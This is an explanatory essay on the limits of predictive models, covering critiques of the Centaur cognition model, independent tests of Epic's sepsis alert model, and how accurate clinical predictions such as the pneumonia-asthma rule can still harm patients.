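The best argument for a tool like Centaur is a case study in the same paper that used it to improve a theory. People chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning language model, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most accurate expert.

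The team turned this into a formula and compared models by the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable settings and L is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices together. Lower is better, and the first term penalises complexity. The suggested rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study. Centaur scored 72.5, so the choices were much more predictable than the rule implied.

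Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In one of them, the first and fourth experts liked product A, while the second, third and fourth liked product B. The rule picks B, which has three positive ratings to A's two, but the participant chose A. In all the other choices they found, people also sided with a better expert against the majority. The team therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of the count and the better expert's opinion. The new model, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

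The researchers used an unexplained prediction to find an explanation, which is almost the opposite of what Anderson proposed in "The End of Theory". Psychologists had used the method before, but they needed a large dataset to train a separate network for each task, and this experiment had fewer than 100 participants. This is a single example, chosen by Centaur's developers. A new experiment would test the rule better than a close fit to the data that suggested it.

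### Memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has the same limits as people. Most people can repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur repeated up to 256, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news story from *Science*. The team could also prompt Centaur to give a reaction time of one millisecond, far faster than any person.

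A language model has the whole list of digits in its input, so it doesn't need to remember them. Centaur could learn how often people fail on lists of ordinary length from the digit-span task in Psych-101, though presumably no participants were asked to remember 256 digits. Even a rough theory of memory would rule out success on a list that long, but Centaur can only generalise from its training examples.

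In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers's group also argues that a model could match human behaviour perfectly and still explain none of it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which shows the same time as a clock with hands but works differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the example of the spaceship task, in which some people plan ahead and others mostly repeat whichever choice was last rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mixture but has no explicit mechanism for planning. The transformer that forecast orbits without yielding the law of gravity had much the same gap between prediction and explanation.

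Binz and colleagues end their paper by saying that the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory of the mind, so they do not claim to have a finished theory. The case study is a fair answer to the objection that such a model cannot help to build theories, but it doesn't make Centaur itself a theory.

### Removing the instructions

Other critics suspected that Centaur was relying on a shortcut. People often repeat themselves or alternate between keys, so a model might predict the next choice from earlier ones, whatever the task. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after finding that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they cut the transcripts down to little more than the choices.

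Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University extended the test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the transcripts in three ways.

| Change to the transcript | Centaur compared with the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | Better on all four tasks |
| Everything removed except the choices | Better on two of the four |
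| Instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J" | Better on all four |

Every change made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so it had been using the missing text. But Liu and Ding argue that if a model understood the tasks, removing the instructions should have reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing, and it should have answered "J" when told to.

Their strongest evidence for a shortcut is the result with only the choices left. Removing the instructions alone shows less, because a line about pressing a key and losing 8 points still reveals much of the task. The order to answer "J" is also weaker evidence, because the transcripts still contained the real participants' earlier choices, which did not follow the order. A sensible forecaster would soon learn to ignore an instruction that the participant was ignoring. A better test would be to give Centaur the order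 at the start and let it produce the whole session itself.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about these findings but had received no reply when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that four tasks were too few to refute the whole approach, but that Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

A much broader test came from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101, then removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments and measured how much of eight models' predictive ability remained:

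R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full text).

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score for random guessing. R is 1 if the model's score stays the same and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. For example, if a model's score on a two-option task rises from 0.50 to 0.53, R is (0.69 − 0.53) / (0.69 − 0.50), or about 0.84.

The average R was the same when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when they replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when they left little but the choices. On most tasks, then, a shortcut based only on past choices cannot explain the models' success. Oh and Gobet think the earlier critics' result holds for the sequential tasks those critics examined, but not in general.

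The negative values may exaggerate how much the models depended on the missing details, because they had never trained on transcripts with vague phrases, and unfamiliar input alone can make a model do worse than guessing. Retraining on the altered transcripts would show how much of people's behaviour the choices alone can predict. Because Oh and Gobet also tested relatives of Centaur, their result makes it less likely that Centaur relies mainly on a shortcut but does not rule it out.

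### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

Suppose a participant chooses one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the other 45 times. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the rule is used to generate the choices, it will never switch. Namazova and colleagues used this kind of contrast to argue that Centaur's scores are little evidence of whether it can replace a participant. In the scored tests, the transcript always contained a real person's earlier choices, which helped keep the model's predictions close to that person's behaviour, but when the model simulates a participant, it has only its own earlier choices to go on.

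The team let Centaur play three games on its own. In one game, one of two machines paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. On average, Centaur switched only weakly to the machine that had become better, and in some runs it never switched. Llama switched more clearly, although its predictions were less accurate. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model, so the experiment does not directly measure how much Centaur's behaviour differed from people's.

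The other two games had human data. In the horizon task, participants learn a little about two slot machines and then get either one free choice or six. People with six choices explore more at first, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, people must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur stuck with old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

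Binz and colleagues had also simulated the horizon task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their simulated participants earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. A model can produce realistic scores without reproducing the difference the experiment was designed to reveal, so the two reports are partly compatible, but they still conflict on how well Centaur imitates human exploration.

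### A yardstick for theories

Psychologists can use Centaur to judge theories without treating it as a person. People's choices are somewhat random, so even a perfect theory would not predict all of them, and it is hard to tell how much a theory could improve. Suppose a theory of a two-option task scores 0.60, not far below the 0.69 for guessing. That score alone doesn't show whether the theory is nearly complete or missing a great deal. If a predictive model scores 0.45 on the same choices, the theory is missing something. A psychologist can then look for the choices where the gap is widest, as in the case study.

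Oh and Gobet recommend this use. They cite an earlier study in which a network trained on 82.8 million moves in a four-in-a-row game exposed systematic errors in a theory of how people plan. A predictive model shows only the minimum extent to which behaviour is predictable, since a better model might predict more. But Oh and Gobet's eight main models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion settings, all scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on new participants in familiar experiments, as did their reproduction of the 70-billion-setting Centaur. This suggests that the models are near a limit, although it could be a limit of the training method they share.

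On 18 experiments of kinds not in the training data, the same eight models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03. Only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary language model with no psychological training, though all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments. A psychologist studying a new kind of task therefore can't assume that a model's score is close to the best possible. Part of the gap between model and theory may also come from habits, such as favouring one key, that the theory was never meant to explain.

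### Simulated participants in new studies

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to plan experiments, for example to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. Errors would matter much more here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the true difference in standard deviations. If simulated participants suggest that d is 0.5, she will recruit 64 people per group. If it is really 0.25, she needs 256, and with 64 she has only about a 29% chance of finding the effect. Her volunteers will probably have given their time for nothing, and she may conclude that a real effect does not exist. Had someone tried out the horizon task on Centaur first and got the result that Namazova's team did, they might never have run it on people.

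Centaur's developers acknowledge that Psych-101 mostly represents people from rich Western countries and leaves out experiments that are hard to put into words. Ordinary chatbots are probably worse stand-ins for people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Binz and a larger group, found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant consistently makes it worse at predicting human behaviour.

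Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Three of them had helped to develop Centaur, and Younes Strittmatter had co-written the critical paper with Namazova. They accept that Centaur differs from people in places, but argue that it can still help researchers choose between theories, because for that it has to be right only where the theories disagree.

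The team built an automated system to develop theories of how people choose between two products with up to five ratings each. Language-model agents started with two theories and designed experiments to tell them apart. Centaur simulated the answers of 25 participants per experiment. The agents then decided which theory had done better and rewrote the other. After 25 rounds and 50 simulated experiments, the team tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a given product.

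| Theory | Error on the ten human experiments |
|---|---|
| The two found with simulated participants | 0.021 and 0.034 |
| The two found with human participants | 0.018 and 0.018 |
| Take-the-best (follow the most reliable rating that differs) | 0.110 |
| Tallying (count which product wins on more ratings) | 0.161 |

An error of 0.021 means predictions were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for take-the-best. In the better theory from the simulations, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable and stop if one strongly favours a product. If none does, they add up all the ratings, giving more weight to the reliable ones. The theories found with human participants did slightly better, but the system had derived them from these same ten experiments.

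Take-the-best and tallying are rather easy to beat because both ignore the size of the differences between ratings, which varied in these experiments. A plain weighted sum would have been a harder baseline, and both theories found with human participants were versions of one. The result also comes from a single run on a task that suited Centaur. Psych-101 included a simpler form of the task, with ratings that were only positive or negative. Participants got no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so Centaur's trouble with adapting over a session could not affect the result.

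Jagadish and colleagues therefore suggest using simulated participants early on, while the competing theories make clearly different predictions and the experiments stay close to Centaur's training data, and switching to people once either condition fails. A researcher can check the first condition by comparing the theories' predictions. The second is harder to check because Jagadish and colleagues offer no measure of how close an experiment is to the training data, whereas chemists have such a measure for protein pockets.

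## Sepsis alerts: a model in use before outsiders had tested it

A wrong prediction from Centaur may ruin a psychologist's experiment, but one from a hospital model can lead to a patient's death. The software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by June 2021, when researchers published what they described as the first independent test.

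Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) attributes up to a fifth of all deaths worldwide to it. Doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay with a 4% rise in mortality. If 10% of promptly treated patients die and the 4% is a relative increase, a three-hour delay would raise the death rate to about 11.2%, or one extra death for every 80 patients. The delay may not cause all of that increase, since patients who wait longer for treatment may also differ in other ways.

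Doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until afterwards, says Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the 2021 test, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. No medical theory lets doctors work out which infected patients will develop it, and experts still disagree about how to define it. Dutta and colleagues compare three definitions that American hospitals and researchers use, which combine failing organs, tests for infection and antibiotic treatment in different ways.

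### How the model spread

Researchers had developed many models to detect sepsis, but few hospitals adopted them. According to Healthcare Innovation, companies that sell electronic health records built their own warning systems into software doctors already used. Epic's records system was in 56% of American hospitals and health systems. Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis, so managers had a reason to switch on Epic's sepsis model, and loose federal rules did little to slow them. Fierce Healthcare reported that 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

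The model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability. It multiplies each item in the patient's record, x₁ to x_k, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k)).

Epic chose the weights, b₀ to b_k, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The software calculates a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

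This is the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends, but Epic kept it proprietary. The company says its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, but the public had very little information about it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that nobody had to report centrally when faulty AI led to poor care. Singh became curious about such products when he chaired a committee overseeing machine learning at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had licensed the sepsis model.

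### The Michigan test

From December 2018 to October 2019, 27,697 patients had 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's model, while Epic's information sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.63 means that the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis in 63% of pairs made up of one patient with sepsis and one without. Tech Brew (2021) wrongly reported that the model was correct 63% of the time.

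The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. The published counts allow a rough breakdown of patients with sepsis by whether they received antibiotics in time, meaning within three hours of onset.

| Hospital stays | Number | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, antibiotics in time | about 1,690 | 39% |
| Sepsis, antibiotics late or never given | about 870 | 21% |
| No sepsis | 35,903 | 17% |

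The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. An alert is most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors are slow to treat, but the model flagged only 183 of these, about one in five. It flagged almost the same share of patients without sepsis, and nearly twice the share of patients with sepsis whom doctors treated promptly.

Of the 6,971 hospital stays with an alert, only 843 involved sepsis. Staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports that if they responded to every alert, they would need 109 examinations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. People who get this many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take staff away from sicker patients.

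Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUROC would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's better point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is one for every 38 stays with an alert. A hospital might reasonably decide that this was worth the effort, but before 2021 it would have had only Epic's own figures on which to base that decision.

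The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start at the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not useful to hospitals or patients. In his view, Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

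### Reading the doctors' orders

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at three o'clock and orders a blood test, then orders antibiotics at four. At five the patient's organs begin to fail and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so her score jumps just after four and staff get an alert. A test that counts every prediction made before five would count this alert as almost an hour's warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis since three.

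In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how often this happened in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (which tests for bacteria) and a lactate test (lactate builds up when tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. They then calculated the AUROC several times, each time discarding predictions made after a different point in the stay.

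| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 |
| Before fluids were ordered | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before a blood culture was ordered | 0.53 |
| Before the first order for a blood culture or lactate | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

When the team counted only predictions made before any of the four orders, the model flagged 20% of sepsis cases, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, picking patients at random would have been about as accurate.

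The strictest cut-off may slightly understate the model's usefulness. A lactate test was the first order in nearly half of the cases, and a doctor who orders one may still be unsure whether the patient has sepsis. An alert at that stage could lead her to start antibiotics sooner. But even when the team counted every prediction made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was only 0.55.

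Doctors' orders don't explain the whole fall in accuracy. Any model has less data to use early in a stay. The evaluation method also matters, because Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score, and Lichtner points out that longer stays tend to have higher peaks because they contain more scores. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, 5 hours gives 15 scores and 86 hours gives 258.

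To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple baseline from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before any order. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Both models had less data at the earlier cutoff and were scored the same way, so the extra 0.06 in the Epic model's drop perhaps came from losing information about what doctors were doing.

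Doctors' orders, like the chest tubes in Zech and colleagues' X-ray example, are a shortcut that ordinary external validation could miss. Kamran and colleagues detected this shortcut by evaluating only the predictions made while they could still be useful.

### Different hospitals, different results

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for the first version of the model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of the variation comes from how studies define sepsis, and the study that found 0.83 used diagnostic codes. The model's performance also depends on the patients. In a comparison of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were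 more common. Very sick patients often have abnormal readings for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to detect.

Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, pooled outside tests of five Epic tools in a meta-analysis of 22 studies. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. That is a fair defense of its current products, but many hospitals were still using the first version.

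Two older rules provide a baseline. SIRS counts simple warning signs such as fever and a fast pulse, and SOFA scores how well the organs are working. TechTarget describes a study of five hospitals in which the Epic model was more accurate than these rules at high thresholds, but recognised sepsis later and missed more cases. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that most of its customers used a threshold several points lower, which would give earlier alerts but also more false ones.

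Other developers' models can also lose accuracy in a new place. Lichtner applied a neural network trained on intensive-care records from the United States to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.84 on the American patients and 0.67 on the German ones. When he scored only one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis began, the AUROC in Berlin fell to 0.61. If a hospital compares two models by their published AUROCs, the difference may therefore come from how the models were scored.

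### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic replaced the logistic regression with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage, and let each hospital train the model on its own records. These changes addressed most of the critics' complaints.

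*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. It seems to rely much less on doctors' suspicions than the old version did.

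Hospitals still need to set the new version's alert threshold carefully. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital would have needed a threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37, so copying another hospital's threshold could produce far too many alerts or far too few. The model also gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The team therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

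The alerts were live during this test, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Under the Sepsis-3 definition used in the study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

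Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. In 2024 they recorded the new version's scores for 198,494 encounters without showing them to staff. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition used in federal quality reports and 0.85 for the one used in public health surveillance. It changed little or not at all when the team excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. For Sepsis-3, however, it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Another measure of accuracy rose at that cut-off, so the mix of patients had probably changed, which makes the drop hard to interpret.

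The overall AUROC of 0.89 is high partly because many cases were easy. In 68% of encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A doctor treating patients on a ward should therefore expect the model to perform worse than the overall figure suggests.

False alarms remain common because sepsis is rare. The share of alerts that are correct is

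s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)],

where p is the share of patients who develop sepsis, s is the share of those patients whom the model flags, and f is the share of other patients whom it flags. At the threshold with the best balance between s and f, Dutta and colleagues found p = 0.029, s = 0.824 and f = 0.193, so only about 11% of the alerts were correct. The median warning was 3.4 hours. Staff would have to examine almost nine patients to find one case, much the same as with the old version in Michigan, but they would find 82% of cases instead of 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients, so part of that gain may not come from the model.

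By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, over four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues found that the second version did better at every site and threshold, so hospitals that keep the first are getting worse predictions than they could.

### Sepsis Watch and the evidence on survival

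Duke University's health system developed a machine-learning model called Sepsis Watch. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on about 205,000 patients in a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, a much narrower range than the first Epic model's. The sites were outside Duke, but the test was not fully independent because the team included people from Duke.

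Sepsis Watch may not produce fewer false alarms than the second Epic version. One relevant measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged patients who have sepsis as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It was between 0.18 and 0.25 for Sepsis Watch and 0.24 for the Epic model at Mass General Brigham. These figures depend on how common sepsis is at each site, so they don't show which model is better.

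None of these studies shows whether patients survive more often because of the alerts. Epic said its system had helped doctors save thousands of lives, and cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina in which it was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% once the alerts began. They doubt this result because the study identified patients by billing codes, and staff thinking about sepsis may record milder cases.

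Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year and 20 of them die, so the odds of death are 20 to 80. After the alerts begin, doctors also record 60 mild cases that they would previously have called something else, and all 60 survive. The odds are now 20 to 140, 43% lower, although the alerts have not saved anyone.

The number of people the first version harmed is just as hard to estimate. If doctors had gone on treating patients as before, the cases it missed would have caused no extra harm. Harm would come if doctors took the lack of an alert as reassurance, or if false alarms used up time and antibiotics, and patients' records don't clearly show either. Kamran and colleagues mention a study in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when hospitals used the model. This suggests that the alerts changed little, for better or worse.

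A randomized trial would avoid the problem of changing diagnoses if researchers identified patients the same way with and without alerts. Wong and colleagues cite one trial of sepsis alerts in an emergency department, which their team member Yasir Tarabichi and others published in 2022. The trial's stated aim was to give patients antibiotics sooner. Speed of treatment is a surrogate endpoint, as suppression of extra heartbeats was before CAST, although the evidence linking faster treatment to survival is stronger.

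Trials that count deaths need many more patients. For death rates, the sample-size rule used above for psychology experiments becomes

n = 16 × q × (1 − q) / Δ²,

where n is the number of patients with sepsis in each group, q is the average death rate and Δ is the difference between the groups. If alerts reduced deaths from 10% to 9%, about what the 4% figure predicts for treating every patient three hours sooner, n would be nearly 14,000. Few hospitals see that many cases in a decade. Mass General Brigham recorded 5,832 in under six months, so a group of that size could complete such a trial in a little over two years.

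## Pneumonia and treatment decisions: harm from accurate predictions

The first Epic sepsis model predicted poorly, but even an accurate model can harm patients if doctors use it to decide who gets treatment. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Treating low-risk patients at home saves money and is often safer for them.

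*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided not to try the networks on patients, because another program had found a strange rule in the records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

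### Why asthma seemed to protect people

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent patients who had both straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients' death rate fell below the average. The rule therefore matched the records, but using it to decide who could safely stay at home would have been dangerous.

Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, 25% would die if sent home, and 11% of other patients die under their usual care. If every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, an accurate model would predict a 5% risk of death for them and rank them as lower risk than the other patients. If doctors then sent 100 of them home, 25 would die instead of 5. The records include no asthma patients who were sent home, so neither more records of the same kind nor a held-out test would reveal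 the 25% risk. External validation would also miss it at any hospital that followed the same practice. The distribution shift would begin only when doctors acted on the predictions.

Nobody has tested whether intensive care explains the asthma patients' better survival. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the project's doctors judged this explanation probably right. Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If that explains part of the pattern, they might keep some of their advantage even if they were treated at home. Finding out would mean withholding intensive care from patients who seem to need it, which he considers unethical.

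### What a readable model revealed

The researchers noticed the asthma rule because the program that found it wrote rules that people could read. A network trained on the same records had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive extra care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

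Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It calculates

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of inputs,

where each f is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method that is much harder to read. The asthma pattern was still there. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

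The case supports Rudin's argument for readable models, but the doctors questioned the asthma rule only because it contradicted what they already knew. The model also associated cancer with a higher risk of death, as expected. If cancer patients had received extra care, the model would have understated their risk, and the result would still have looked sensible. In a field with weaker theory, researchers would recognize fewer of a model's errors because they would have less knowledge to check it against.

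Repairing the model also requires outside knowledge. Deleting the asthma term would treat asthma as harmless, and the records don't contain the correct value for the term, so an expert has to supply one.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a related fault in BEACON, a model in current use that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. BEACON relies partly on how recently doctors ordered laboratory tests, which reflects how worried they are. A patient's risk score can therefore fall because her test results are old, and doctors may think she is improving. The developers had expected an effect like this but did not detect it until the model was in use.

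### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under their usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk in hospital and the risk at home. The difference between two such figures is the effect of the treatment:

effect(x) = P(survival if treated, for patients like x) − P(survival if untreated, for patients like x).

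van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, describe a common approach in which developers ignore which patients in their records were treated. The resulting model estimates risk "under current care", which includes the benefit of whatever treatment similar patients received. British family doctors use one such model, QRISK3, to help decide who should take statins to prevent heart disease. Its developers ignored statins that patients started after their risk was first assessed. A patient may have a low score because many people like her later took the drug, and a doctor who reads the score as her risk without statins may wrongly decide she doesn't need them.

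Including the treatment as an input and comparing the predictions with and without it may not fix the problem. The comparison can be wrong even about whether a treatment helps, as in this invented hospital, which treats mostly its sickest patients.

| | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 96 of 160 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 38 of 40 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
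| All patients | 134 of 200 (67%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. But if the hospital didn't record how ill people were, a model would predict 67% survival with treatment and 80% without it. Each prediction would be accurate for the patients who received that care, but a doctor who took the difference as the treatment's effect would stop using the treatment.

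van Geloven and colleagues found the same problem in PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for blood pressure, it gives a five-year risk of 15%. If a user changes only the entry for medication to "no", the risk falls to 11%. People who take these drugs tend to have had high blood pressure diagnosed earlier, and the model doesn't include that diagnosis.

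A model that includes too much information can also mislead. A model based on more than 17 million British adults estimated a lower risk of dying from Covid-19 for smokers than for non-smokers. One likely reason is that its inputs included lung diseases, which smoking causes, so part of smoking's harm was counted as harm from those diseases. The researchers had warned against interpreting the figures as causal effects, but French policymakers almost left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

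### Twenty more deaths and a better score

In the asthma example, a hospital that kept checking its model would eventually notice a problem, because patients ranked as the safest would be dying at a high rate and the AUROC would fall. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that in other cases a model can cause deaths while its AUROC rises.

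A hypothetical hospital treats two groups of 100 patients each. In group A, 80 survive, and in group B, 40 do. The hospital's model accurately predicts these survival rates. Because the treatment is scarce, the hospital withholds it from group B, whose prospects are poor. Without it, only 20 of 100 patients in group B survive.

| | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
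| Everyone treated | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Treatment withheld from B | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |

To calculate the AUROC, pair each survivor with each patient who died. When everyone is treated there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. In 80 × 60 = 4,800 of them, the survivor is from A and the other patient from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 80 × 20 + 40 × 60 = 4,000, both are from the same group and have the same score, which counts as half. The AUROC is

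(4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 ≈ 0.71.

After the change there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 80 × 80 = 6,400 correctly, and 80 × 20 + 20 × 80 = 3,200 are ties, so the AUROC is

(6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

Withholding treatment widened the gap between the groups' survival rates and made the patients easier to rank. Twenty more people died, but a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would think its model had improved.

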